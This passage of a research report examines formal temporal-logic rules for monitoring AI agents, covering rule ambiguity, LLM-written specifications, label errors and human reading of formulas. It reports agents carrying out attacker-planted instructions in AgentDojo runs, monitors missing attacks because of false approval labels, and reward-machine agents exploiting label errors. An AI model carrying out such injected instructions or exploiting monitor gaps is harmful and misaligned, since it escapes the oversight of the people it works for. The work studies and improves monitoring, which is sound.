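Coppola's first attempt at the code also misread the procedure in three places where all three readings agree. One of these mistakes put about two dozen deputies in the wrong district. Comparison with the official list of winners revealed the mistakes, and the official minutes settled what the code should do.

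Rules for agents can depend on order too. Suppose a rule blocks purchases by any department that has spent its budget, and two agents in one department try to buy something at the same moment. If there is money for only one purchase, the monitor blocks whichever it reads second.

### Narrowing the readings in advance

Parliament could remove the ambiguity in the Italian clause by rewriting it, or the courts could require everyone to interpret it one way. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) tried both remedies on rules written in English, with language models as the interpreters.

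Researchers took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and rephrased each as a requirement, such as "your response must demonstrate caution". Five open-weight models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85% of the conversations.

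This measure makes disagreement look large because it counts a conversation as a disagreement if even one of the five models dissents. If each model independently departed from a shared verdict 13% of the time, about half the conversations would have a dissenter. The rules are also much vaguer than a ban on unapproved deletions.

He and colleagues therefore also used entropy, which takes the size of the split into account:

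`D = − Σ P(y) log P(y)`

Here P(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y. With base-2 logarithms, D is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

To constrain interpretation, He and colleagues gave all five judges the same instruction about how to read a rule. They tested twelve such instructions on 5,000 conversations and the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. One was to read the rule narrowly, by its wording, another was to read it broadly, by its purpose, and the other ten came from specific legal maxims.

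For all five rules, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction. Many instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit. He and colleagues chose the rules with the most disagreement, so these had more room for improvement than the other 51.

They also argue, incorrectly, that permitting fewer interpretations of a rule can never increase entropy in theory, because fewer options remain. Suppose nine of ten interpretations find a violation and one does not, so entropy is 0.47. If a company then permits only the dissenting interpretation and one of the others, entropy rises to 1. Entropy cannot rise if the company permits a single interpretation and every judge follows it correctly.

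Someone must still choose that interpretation, and the choice can change the verdict. He and colleagues found cases in which the same model gave opposite verdicts under the narrow and broad instructions.

For the other remedy, they had a language model rewrite a rule repeatedly until a judge model gave more similar verdicts under the twelve instructions. In general terms, the aim is to find the set of rules C that minimises

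`max over s of D_C(s) + λ Ω(C)`

The first part is the disagreement in the most contested situation, s. The second is a penalty Ω, weighted by λ, for features such as excessive length, poor readability or too many changes from the original. He et al. report that both remedies significantly improved agreement.

However, the formula doesn't measure whether the rewritten rule still serves the original purpose. A rule such as "The response must contain at least one word" would produce almost perfect agreement. A penalty for changes makes such a rewrite less likely, but a tiny change, such as inserting "not", can still reverse a rule. Someone who knows the rule's purpose therefore has to approve the rewritten version.

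### Specifications written by language models

Horner and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder can formalise only four or five pages of law a day by hand. They therefore tested whether language models could do the work, using the rules on customer complaints in Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. The models wrote rules in the same kind of logic that Witt and colleagues' coders used. Horner and colleagues compared the models' rules with an expert's version, in which they counted 52 rules.

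The table shows results for models given detailed instructions, three examples and one clause at a time. A rule counts as a match if its conditions and conclusion both mean the same as those of one of the expert's rules.

| Model | Rules written | Rules that match | Share of the expert's rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57 | 36 | 69% |
| o4-mini | 51 | 30 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 31 | 60% |
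| GPT-4o | 47 | 32 | 62% |

In these comparisons, the models never labelled an obligation as a permission or a prohibition, or the reverse. Rules failed to match mainly because their conditions differed or the text was divided differently. When GPT-4o received all the clauses at once, a larger share of its rules matched (29 of 36), but it wrote fewer rules, and they matched only 56% of the expert's.

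A model that didn't match the expert's version was not always wrong. The code requires a phone company to tell customers how it prioritises complaints if they are dissatisfied with the timeframe or want their complaint treated as urgent. The expert's version had rules only for the dissatisfied customers, so some models lost marks for including both groups. Researchers also counted the expert's rules differently, and those who had used the same version earlier reported 36 rather than 52.

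The comparison with an expert also doesn't show whether the models agree with each other. DeepSeek-R1 found 31 of the expert's 52 rules and GPT-4o found 32, so they could have found anywhere from 11 to 31 of the same rules. Dhole and colleagues provide more direct evidence, from programs that models wrote to score medical answers. The most and least accurate programs differed by 13 percentage points in accuracy, so they must have reached different results in at least 13% of cases.

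A single model may also turn the same rule into different specifications on different runs. Horner and colleagues found that output varied even with the temperature set to zero and the random seed fixed. A company that adopts one of a model's specifications therefore takes the same risk as a RULERS user who locks the first bundle the model produces.

The models in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But better models cannot remove every difference. As Horner and colleagues note, only a court can interpret a legal text authoritatively, and only for the provisions disputed before it.

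### Using a second writer

None of these experiments had several people independently formalise the same rule for an agent and then compared the verdicts on the same recorded runs. A company could do this by having two people formalise one of its policies without talking to each other, then using a monitor to apply both versions to its stored logs. If the verdicts differ on 12 runs out of 5,000, the policy's owner can read those 12 and decide what the rule should mean.

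Stored logs may not contain the situation that separates two versions. For formulas without data such as account numbers, a program can search for one directly, by looking for a trajectory that satisfies one formula and violates the other. Suppose one writer lets an approval cover every later deletion, and the other requires a new approval each time:

`□ ( deletion → ◆ approval )`

`□ ( deletion → ● ( ¬deletion S approval ) )`

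The second formula requires an approval before each deletion, with no other deletion in between. The program would return a three-step trajectory, an approval followed by two deletions. The manager can say, without reading either formula, whether the agent should have asked again before the second deletion.

Two reviewers with the same English guideline may not discover that they read it differently until they disagree about a case. If each writes the guideline as a formula, a program can find differences between the formulas before any agent acts. But the comparison can't reveal a mistake that both reviewers made or a question that neither considered.

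The main drawback of a second specification is the time it takes to write, which a language model can reduce. A specification that matches only two-thirds of an expert's rules is not good enough to use alone, but comparing it with the expert's version may reveal something the expert missed, as happened with the customers who wanted urgent treatment.

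## How far verdicts depend on the labelling function

Two writers can agree on every symbol of a formula and still get different verdicts from the same log, because a monitor reads only the labels. If σ is the raw record of a run, L the labelling function and φ the formula, then

`verdict = monitor( φ, L(σ) )`

The monitors that returned identical verdicts on the STAC attacks agreed only on the outer step.

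### One false approval

A wrong label affects only one verdict when a rule concerns a single call, but it can affect later verdicts when the rule depends on history. If the labelling function misreads the amount of one transfer, a monitor for "no transfer above 1,000 euros" misjudges only that transfer. In `□ ( deletion → ◆ approval )`, however, `◆ approval` stays true for the rest of the run once any step is labelled *approval*, even if nobody approved anything.

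The mistaken keyword "ack" lowered the detection rate in the first results of Kekatos and colleagues. AgentDojo's Slack tasks include 595 calls to `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack`, whose names contain "ack". After each of these calls, the monitor ignored every risky action in the rest of that run. It flagged 40.3% of the successful attacks on Slack tasks, compared with 63.9% when the keyword was corrected and the formulas were left unchanged.

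The table shows what each kind of wrong label does to the deletion rule.

| Wrong label | Effect |
|---|---|
| False *deletion* | At most one false alarm |
| Missed *deletion* | At most one missed violation |
| False *approval* | Every later unapproved deletion passes |
| Missed *approval* | Every later deletion raises a false alarm, until the labelling function recognises an approval |

Other rules can reverse the direction of the error. Suppose an agent may not email outsiders once it has opened a confidential file, written `□ ( external_email → ¬◆ confidential )`. If the labelling function wrongly labels the third step *confidential*, every later email to an outsider counts as a violation.

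### A hundred labels at 99%

Suppose a labelling function assigns one label per step, gets each one right 99% of the time, and makes its errors independently. The chance that it labels a whole history of 100 steps correctly is

`0.99^100 ≈ 0.37`

With three propositions to label at each step, the chance of an error-free history is about 5%. Even with one label per step, the labelling function could make only about one error in 10,000 labels to have a 99% chance of an error-free history.

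Many label errors don't change the verdict, so 37% is not the share of correct verdicts. Suppose an agent deletes a file at step 100 and nobody has approved it. If every step has a 1% chance of a false *approval* label, at least one appears in 63% of such runs, and the monitor then wrongly passes the deletion. If the manager did approve the deletion earlier, the monitor raises a false alarm only when the labelling function misses that approval and adds no false one at another step. With a 1% chance of missing the approval, this happens in about 0.4% of runs. A labelling function with equal rates of false and missed approvals therefore makes this rule very lenient.

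The formula can limit the effect of labelling errors. If an approval counts for only ten steps, the monitor misses about 10% of the unapproved deletions instead of 63%. A specification writer might therefore add a time limit to compensate for unreliable labels, even if the manager has no view on how long an approval should last.

A high accuracy figure also says little about rare events. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a simulated office with 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. A sensor gives the right answer 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee on the square. When it reports coffee, the probability that there is any is only

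`(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65`

If approvals are as rare in an agent's log as coffee machines are in that office, a third of the approvals that such a labelling function detects are false positives.

In practice, label errors are often not independent. A keyword list gives a tool the same label at every call. If the list is right about 99% of tool names and a run uses five different tools, the run has about a 95% chance of having every label correct, however many calls it makes. But when the list is wrong about a tool, it mislabels every call to that tool in every run, as happened with the 595 Slack calls.

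Correlated errors also weaken an obvious remedy, which is to use several labellers and take a majority vote. If three labellers were each 99% accurate and made independent errors, the majority would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the chance of an error-free history of 100 steps would rise from 37% to 97%. Language models don't make independent errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges classified 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then k judges are worth about

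`k / ( 1 + (k − 1)ρ )`

independent ones. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. They were not labelling an agent's steps, and the correlation might be different there, but a company should measure it before relying on a vote.

### Five rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues measured how such rules perform by replaying agent runs that the makers of three benchmarks had published. Their main results come from AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, which is long out of date, although the study tests the monitor rather than the agent. An attacker had planted an instruction in 6,680 of the usable runs, and the agent carried it out in 1,931 of these. Another 123 runs were harmless.

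They wrote five generic rules, each of which requires an approval before a certain kind of action:

- destroying something, for example by deleting or cancelling it;
- removing a protection, for example by disabling or unlocking it;
- committing money;
- sending or sharing data;
- operating a device or changing a setting.

The labelling function classifies a call by keywords in the tool's name. It labels the call destructive if the name contains "purge", financial if it contains "transfer", and an approval if it contains "consent".

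The monitor flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22% to 38%). Kekatos and colleagues consider the monitor good enough to select runs for a person to review, but not to block calls automatically. The share of successful attacks it flagged ranged from 48% to 92% across 22 models.

A flag anywhere in the run counts as a detection, even if the monitor flagged a legitimate email and missed the harmful call. Such coincidences probably explain only a minority of the detections, because the monitor flagged only 938 (20%) of the 4,749 runs where the attack failed, far below its rate for successful attacks.

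In 52% of the successful attacks, the first flag came before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. That would have given a person or program a chance to intervene. In another 18%, the first flag came only at the final harmful call.

The rules' performance varied widely by domain. On banking tasks, the five rules together caught 97% of the successful attacks but also flagged 19 of 24 harmless runs, since banking agents mostly move money. On travel tasks, they caught only 16.5% of the attacks and flagged 11% of the harmless runs. They also did poorly on R-Judge, flagging 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records there involve the content of a message, such as private information or bad advice, which can't be detected from a tool's name.

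The temporal operator had no effect on the AgentDojo figures. Because the logs contained no approvals, the monitor flagged every run with a risky type of call, just as the cruder bank rule flagged every transfer. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a plain keyword filter would have given the same verdicts. The 70.1% and 29.3% figures therefore depend entirely on how the labelling function sorts tools into types.

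### The same formulas with different labels

To check the keywords, Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tool names by hand without looking at the detection results. Keyword matching had given these tools 30 risk labels, of which 27 were correct (precision 0.90). The hand labelling contained 32 risk labels, including those 27 (recall 0.84). Four of the five missed labels were for two of the six tools that send data out and two of the nine financial tools.

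They then ran the same five rules under four different labellings.

| Labelling function | Successful AgentDojo attacks flagged | Harmless AgentDojo runs flagged | STAC attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Hand labels for the 54 tools, keywords for the rest | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Keywords plus any risk label they had missed | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Keywords, but no risk label for tools that match several classes | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |

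With the formulas fixed, the share of harmless runs flagged ranges from about a quarter to more than two fifths, depending on the labelling function. Kekatos and colleagues call the results moderately sensitive to the labels. That seems a fair description of the results for attacks, but it understates the effect on harmless runs. A company that switched from the most cautious labelling to the hand labels would get more than two thirds more false alarms.

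The more accurate hand labels also made the monitor worse at separating successful attacks from harmless runs. It flagged successful attacks at 2.4 times the rate of harmless runs with the keyword labels, and at 1.8 times with the hand labels. The rules forbid every risky call without an approval, and no run contains an approval, so some harmless runs go unflagged only because the keywords miss a risky tool. Correcting the labels applies this crude rule to those runs too. A team that judged its labelling function only by the number of false alarms might therefore leave the labelling errors in place.

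Kekatos and colleagues chose their keyword list before measuring any results, and changed it only when they found that it matched the wrong tools. At first the monitor flagged 61.6% of successful attacks and 31.7% of harmless runs. One correction removed false approvals, most of them caused by the keyword "ack", and raised these figures to 70.2% and 32.5%. The false approvals had kept the monitor from flagging about 165 successful attacks.

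The other error was that the keyword "transaction" matched `get_most_recent_transactions`, so looking up past payments counted as making a payment. Excluding tools that only read data changed the figures to 70.1% and 29.3%. The correction affected one attack in a thousand, but it cleared four of the 40 harmless runs that the monitor had flagged.

The corrected list probably still contains errors of this kind. It includes "grant" among the approvals, so a tool named `grant_access` would count as one. In an R-Judge record, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. A monitor using this list could treat that act as permission for whatever the agent does next. An auditor could look for such errors by listing, for each risky action, the event the monitor accepted as approval. Most logs contain few approvals, so the auditor's list would be short, and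 anyone who read it would notice that `invite_user_to_slack` is not an approval.

### Why the payee rule did better

The payee rule, which lowered the benign firing rate on banking tasks from 44% to 24%, avoids the problem of missing approvals. It needs only account numbers, which appear in the results of the agent's lookups. In the five harmless runs it cleared, the money went to accounts that had already appeared as a sender or recipient, so here the verdict does depend on history.

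The payee rule brought a modest but consistent improvement. It lowered the benign firing rate for 20 of the 22 models and left it unchanged for the other two, with a median reduction of 8 percentage points across all 22. A similar rule for email, which flags only recipients who have not appeared in a directory or calendar, lowered the benign firing rate on office tasks from 15.2% to 10.9%. But it also caught fewer attacks, 39.2% compared with 42.5% under the generic rule on sending data.

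The labelling error with "transaction" had hidden part of this benefit. When Kekatos and colleagues first tested the payee rule alongside the others, the rate of false alarms about payments did not seem to change, because the monitor was also counting lookups as payments. Anyone comparing the two formulas then would have concluded that naming the payee was useless.

### What the log leaves out

AgentDojo's runs contain no user approvals, so better keywords could not have found any. In all 6,899 runs, including those without usable tool calls, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone. An approval is a response to a proposal, and the user never gets a chance to respond. None of the benchmark's 68 tools provides a way to request approval either.

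In STAC, the user can reply during the run, and the number of approvals found depends on how one looks for them. Kekatos and colleagues found approvals in six of the 483 chains when they used tool names, in 39 when they searched the user's messages strictly for words that give permission, and in 70 when they searched more loosely. Only three chains had an approval before the harmful step, where it could have changed the verdict.

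They compared these logs with 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C. The benchmark's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it changes anything. Customers send about seven messages per run. In 52.5% of the runs, the customer gave explicit permission before the change. Each time, the customer was answering a message in which the agent had only talked and had not yet called a tool.

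Not every run includes a change, so the share is higher among runs that do, about 59%. In the remaining 41%, either the agent broke the policy or the customer agreed in words that the search didn't recognise. A monitor would flag both cases. τ-bench also doesn't label attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues could not test whether their rules would detect attacks better on logs that contain approvals.

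None of the three attack benchmarks records the time of each step, whether an action is reversible, or the state of the system before and after it. Kekatos and colleagues could not use them to test timed rules, such as one that consent expires after 24 hours, so they wrote their own logs. They propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including the time, the object and an identifier for any approval, but note that an approval field will stay empty unless the user has a chance to approve something. Labels also depend on the record, so they can be trusted only as far as whoever can write to it.

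### Labels that need judgment

A customer's "yes" is an approval only if the agent has just proposed something, so the labelling function may need to read earlier steps as well. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, define it to allow this:

`L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^P`

Here I is the set of the agent's inputs, O is the set of its outputs, and the plus sign means that L takes a whole sequence of inputs and outputs. In their system, a language model classifies each proposition as true or false at each step, and a program then checks the temporal formula.

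They found that small models used in this way matched or outperformed leading models that judged whole logs on their own. The leading models became less accurate at temporal reasoning as the events moved further apart and as the number of rules and propositions grew. This is a good reason to have a program do the counting and ordering, because its accuracy doesn't drop when events are far apart, such as an invoice at step 3 and a payment at step 300.

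A formal specification doesn't make the labels less open to dispute. One example rule requires an agent to "warmly greet" each customer before anything else. The formula specifies when the greeting must come, but a model has to label "Hello, how can I help?" as warm or not. Two companies could adopt the same formula and monitor and still disagree about most greetings.

### Learning from uncertain labels

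The same problem is worse for researchers who train agents with reward machines, because the agents can learn to exploit label errors. These researchers have proposed several ways to deal with it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, assumed that a true labelling function exists but that the agent cannot consult it when it acts. They examined two common ways to manage without it, one of which is to treat the likelier value of each proposition as the truth. In a simulated town, an agent has to drive through a junction to collect a package. Its camera faces only forwards, so it cannot see the traffic light if it reverses through the junction. The light is green more often than red, so the likelier label is "not red". When Li and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2024, agents trained this way often reversed through red lights.

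The other method keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine and treats every step as new, independent evidence. In a simulated house, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the agent can't tell until it enters the kitchen. If it waits outside for t steps, this method puts the probability that the dishes have been clean at some point at

`1 − (2/3)^t`

After five steps that figure is 87%, although the agent has learned nothing and the correct figure is still one in three. In the 2024 experiments, such agents often stayed in the hallway and never cleaned anything.

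The 2022 solution used a neural network that reads the whole history and predicts the state of the reward machine directly, instead of labelling individual steps. The network can therefore learn that the dishes don't change while the agent waits outside. In both simulated worlds, agents with this network did about as well as agents that could see the machine's true state. Li and colleagues extended the work to a simulated robot car in 2024 and got similar results. They also proved that when an agent sees only part of its surroundings, neither of the two common methods can always give the right probabilities, even with the best possible estimates of the labels.

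The network needs correct answers to learn from. In 2024, Li and colleagues gave it 2,000 episodes in each of three simulated worlds, with the true labels and the true state of the machine at every step. A simulator can supply these automatically because its programmers decided what counts as a red light. For an agent that manages a company's files, people would have to label the training runs by hand. Li and colleagues admit that some events may be too rare to learn from, and approvals could well be one of them.

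Using the network also loses some of the advantages of explicit rules. It predicts the state of one specific machine, so a company that changes its rule has to retrain it. An auditor who asks why the monitor treated a deletion as approved would get a probability rather than an event in the log.

Parac and colleagues' system does not need true labels. It requires the error rates of each sensor and assumes that each proposition depends only on its own sensor. It also requires certain knowledge of whether each run succeeded, failed or was unfinished, which they suggest a human supervisor could provide. The system samples label sequences that fit the sensor readings and searches for a simple reward machine that explains most of them, so it recovers both the rule and the agent's progress through it.

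In most of Parac and colleagues' tests, only the sensor for the first required event was unreliable. When it was right 90% of the time, agents with a learned machine eventually performed about as well as agents with a human-written one, though they took longer to train. At 80% they still did well on most tasks, but when they had to visit a series of places in order, performance was good for up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. Parac and colleagues explain this with the same arithmetic as the 100-step history, since error-free records of success become rarer as tasks get longer.

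With several unreliable sensors, the learned machine did better than the correct one. In the correct machine, small chances of a false "coffee" and a false "office" added up over a long run until the system wrongly registered the agent as finished. This error built up more slowly in the learned machine. A specification that is right for perfect labels may therefore not be the best one for the labels an organisation has.

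The system still treats repeated readings as independent. In one of their examples, an agent stands on the same square while its coffee sensor gives the same reading three times, and the probability the system assigns to the agent having coffee rises from 65% to 96%. They found that this made little difference in their experiments.

All these methods assume that each label has a true value that somebody could in principle supply. That is reasonable for a traffic light but less so for an approval, where one rule writer accepts "clear out the old invoices" and another requires a click. If the question is whether the agent behaved acceptably, even the final outcome that Parac and colleagues need is a judgment. Two trained students disagreed on that question in a fifth of the runs in Jia and colleagues' benchmark.

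A company can find out which problem it has by asking two people to label the same few hundred steps separately. If they agree with each other but not with the labelling function, the error is an ordinary one that better keywords or a better model can fix. If they disagree about whether a message was an approval, more training data will only teach the model one person's answer, and whoever owns the policy has to decide what counts as an approval.

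## Whether people can check what a formal specification says

Once the policy's owner has decided what counts as an approval, somebody writes the decision into a labelling function and a formula, and the owner needs to know whether they got it right. Supporters call formal rules open to audit, but an audit can mean three different jobs:

- replaying a verdict, by running the monitor over the labelled log again;
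- checking the formula's meaning, by asking whether it forbids what the owner wanted to forbid and allows the rest;
- asking for the reason why the company chose this rule and not another.

Formal notation ensures that a verdict can be reproduced, as the four monitors' identical verdicts on the STAC attacks showed, but it does not explain the reason for the verdict. An auditor still has to work out what the specification means.

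### A game of capture the flag

Many researchers have assumed that people can check what a formal specification means. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable. Three cited social science research in support, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

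Siu and colleagues then ran a test with 62 adults, most from a university's volunteer pool and some from research groups in formal methods. Each participant saw a grid map and a specification of how the blue team may move. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfies the specification wins, some plan that satisfies it loses, or no plan can satisfy it. Everyone answered 30 questions and earned a little money for each correct answer.

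Mean accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored 33%. But half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so a participant who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to think that a specification guaranteed a win. They were right more often than wrong when it did, and wrong more often than right when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For an auditor, this error is worse than the opposite one, because an auditor's job is to find the bad runs that a specification allows.

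Participants who knew more about formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 most familiar with the field were very confident, and just as confident when wrong. So a company can't rely on an expert's certainty that a formula is right.

Participants saw each specification as a raw formula, as indented English or as a decision tree. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, which is a reason to be careful with studies that only ask for opinions. *SpecSyn* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to write specifications for computer programs. On a scale of 1 to 5, 17 graduate students rated the system's specifications about as highly as the reference specifications, but their ratings don't show whether they would have noticed a mistake.

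In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people think harder. Their 55 participants judged specifications for a similar game as either safe or faulty. Some answered directly. Others had to draw three winning runs that satisfied the specification before calling it safe, or one losing run before calling it faulty. For some of those who drew runs, a monitor rejected any run that broke the specification.

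Accuracy was 62% without drawing, 66% with drawing, and 67% with drawing and the monitor. The differences were not significant, although the people who drew runs spent about twice as long. A specification that allows one losing run may also allow many winning ones, so three winning runs are weak evidence that every allowed run wins. Without the monitor, about a third of the runs people drew did not satisfy the specification.

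Neither experiment gives an error rate for a bank's auditors. Most participants were new to temporal logic, and they had to consider every possible route across a map. The approval rule for deletions is shorter than any formula they saw and involves no geometry.

### Trained readers and short formulas

People with training also misread short formulas. Two researchers at Brown University attended a talk on robot planning and noticed a mistake in its brief introduction to temporal logic that the speaker and the rest of the audience had missed. This led to the study *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), which tested students taking a logic course and researchers who already knew temporal logic.

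In tasks mostly about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light, participants translated formulas into English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and judged whether a sequence of lights satisfied a formula. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, later repeated the tasks for runs that end, as agents' logs do. Their participants included 24 people reached through a research symposium on that kind of logic.

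| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| 24 symposium attendees and colleagues, 2023 | 20% | 34% |

Every group made fewer mistakes reading formulas than writing them, which is encouraging for auditors, who mostly read. The error rates probably overstate how often people misread ordinary formulas, because the researchers picked questions that people had got wrong before. But a reader can translate `Red U Green`, where U means "until", as "red is on until green is on" without knowing what the formula requires. The 2022 study added the questions about particular sequences partly for this reason.

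### A card charged twice

One common mistake concerns the phrase "exactly once". Suppose a company wants its agent to charge a customer's card exactly once per order, and someone writes

`◇ ( charge ∧ ○ □ ¬charge )`

The white diamond means "eventually", that is, at this step or a later one, and the circle means "at the next step". Put into English, the formula requires that the agent eventually charges the card and from the next step on never charges it again. That sounds right, but a monitor gives these verdicts:

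| Run | Intended verdict | Monitor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| charge, email | No violation | No violation |
| charge, charge, email | Violation | No violation |
| email, charge | No violation | Violation |

Any charge can satisfy "eventually", though a reader tends to take it to mean the first charge. In the second run, the second charge has no charge after it, so it satisfies the part in brackets, and the monitor passes a run that bills the customer twice. In the third run, the only charge is the last step. In the logic of finite runs, a formula that starts with the circle is false when there is no next step, so the monitor flags a harmless run.

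A version that looks backwards avoids both faults:

`◇ charge ∧ □ ( charge → ¬ ● ◆ charge )`

It requires at least one charge, and no charge may have another before it.

The study of finite runs used the sentence "red is on exactly once". Fourteen people, including some from the symposium, made the error in the second run, which was among the most frequent errors. Two researchers in formal methods had already made it in the 2022 study.

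Readers also assume an "always" that the formula doesn't contain. In standard temporal logic, `deletion → ◆ approval` without the box applies only to the first step. An agent that searches the files first and then deletes them without approval satisfies it. Leaving out an "always" was the most common error in writing formulas in the 2022 study. MonPoly evaluates its formula at every step, so the same formula can be correct there but nearly useless in a tool that checks it only at the first step.

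People also misread "until" (`U`). The formula `read_only U approval` requires an approval to arrive at some point, which about half of the 2021 students overlooked. If the agent only reads files and no approval ever arrives, the run violates the formula, though most managers would see nothing wrong with what the agent did.

The same mistakes recur, so teachers can target them. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor that adapts its questions to the misconceptions a learner seems to have. Practice may well help, but the researchers in the table had experience with the logic and still got more than a quarter of the written formulas wrong.

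### Judging runs instead of formulas

In the study of finite runs, every group did best at judging whether a particular run satisfied a formula. A policy's owner can judge whether a run is acceptable without reading the formula, as with the two writers' deletion rules.

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes PICK, a tool based on this idea. A language model turns the user's sentence into several candidate formulas, and a program finds runs on which the candidates disagree. The user accepts or rejects each run. A candidate is normally dropped after two of the user's answers contradict it, and the process ends with one candidate or none. For the card rule, the run "charge, charge, email" would distinguish the faulty formula from the correct one.

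They tested PICK on three sentences from the earlier studies, including "exactly once". The candidate formulas had been written by trained people in those studies and included a correct one for each sentence. The 50 participants were online workers with some programming experience who were not expected to know temporal logic, and they never saw the formulas. Participants ended with the correct formula in 56% of cases, typically after 8 to 13 judgments. The trained people had written a correct formula in 43% of cases in one earlier study and 44% in the other.

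The comparison favours the novices because they chose among three to nine formulas, while the trained people had to write their own. The advantage was clear only for "exactly once". Even so, the novices, who could not have read the formulas, did about as well as the trained people, though they got 44% of the cases wrong.

The user has to trust that one of the candidates is right. In a companion test on regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, none of the candidates for calendar dates was correct. Only 26% of the participants who chose from a list noticed this, compared with 66% to 70% of those who judged examples. But in a test on access-control policies, the participants who judged examples were two to four times as likely to reject every candidate even though one was correct. This mistake is safer than accepting a wrong policy, because a user left with no policy at least knows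 that something is wrong.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that searches beyond a short list of formulas. In its example, a robot must deliver an object after picking it up. The user accepts a run with a pickup followed by a delivery, rejects one in which both happen in the same step, and gives the hint that a delivery should follow a pickup. The program then looks for further formulas that fit these answers and asks the user about runs on which the formulas differ, such as two pickups followed by one delivery. Such methods rely on the user knowing which behaviour is right. A manager who has never thought about whether one approval covers two deletions may answer inconsistently.

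Examples help specialists in logic too. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which expresses dangerous traffic situations as formulas, used a tool that generates example runs to find gaps between the formulas and their intended meaning.

However, for most versions of temporal logic, examples can't completely settle what a formula means. ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues (2026) proved in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* that no finite set of finite runs rules out every wrong formula in these versions. Suppose a rule requires an approval at the first step, and the owner tests it on a thousand runs of at most 50 steps. A faulty formula that also accepts an approval at step 61 gives the same verdicts as the correct one on every run. Longer test runs would catch this formula but not one that accepts an approval at a still later step. Examples can distinguish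 between listed formulas, but they can't show that the list is complete.

The example runs also consist of labels, so a manager who judges them has not checked the labelling function. To check it, the manager would need to see the original messages and tool calls.

### Back into English

Another remedy is to translate the formula back into English. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has language models explain each formula they write and match its parts to parts of the original requirement. It also discusses a program that draws a formula as a timeline.

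An owner who relies on a model to explain the formula has to trust the explanation. If the model is also given the original requirement, it may repeat that requirement even when the formula means something else. A company can reduce this risk by giving only the formula to a second model. Current models would probably explain a short formula correctly, but the owner could still misunderstand a correct explanation. Siu and colleagues' participants were no more accurate with English than with symbols.

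Explaining a formula in English brings back the ambiguity that the formula removed. The *Eventually, Understanding* slides (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) compare two sentences about a robot. In the first, the robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full, which allows it to stay there afterwards. In the second, its motor is always on until it reaches the destination, which most people would take to mean that the motor then stops. In logic, `on U destination` allows the motor to keep running after the robot arrives, so an explanation that uses "until" would be a fair translation but would still mislead the reader.

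English keywords in a formal language have the same problem. In the language that the 2021 students used, `after` applies to a single statement and means "at the next step". Some students wrote it between two statements, as in ordinary English. The language treated the spaces as "and", so it accepted the formulas without warning, with a meaning that nobody intended. After the study, the board of the modelling language Alloy agreed to change the rule about spaces so that such a formula now produces an error.

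Templates avoid free writing. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a survey, lists tools that accept a restricted form of English or let the user draw the task. The interface in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) uses drop-down menus because its designers thought it would take too long to teach lay users the logic. They revised the menus after watching how people in pilot studies phrased their questions.

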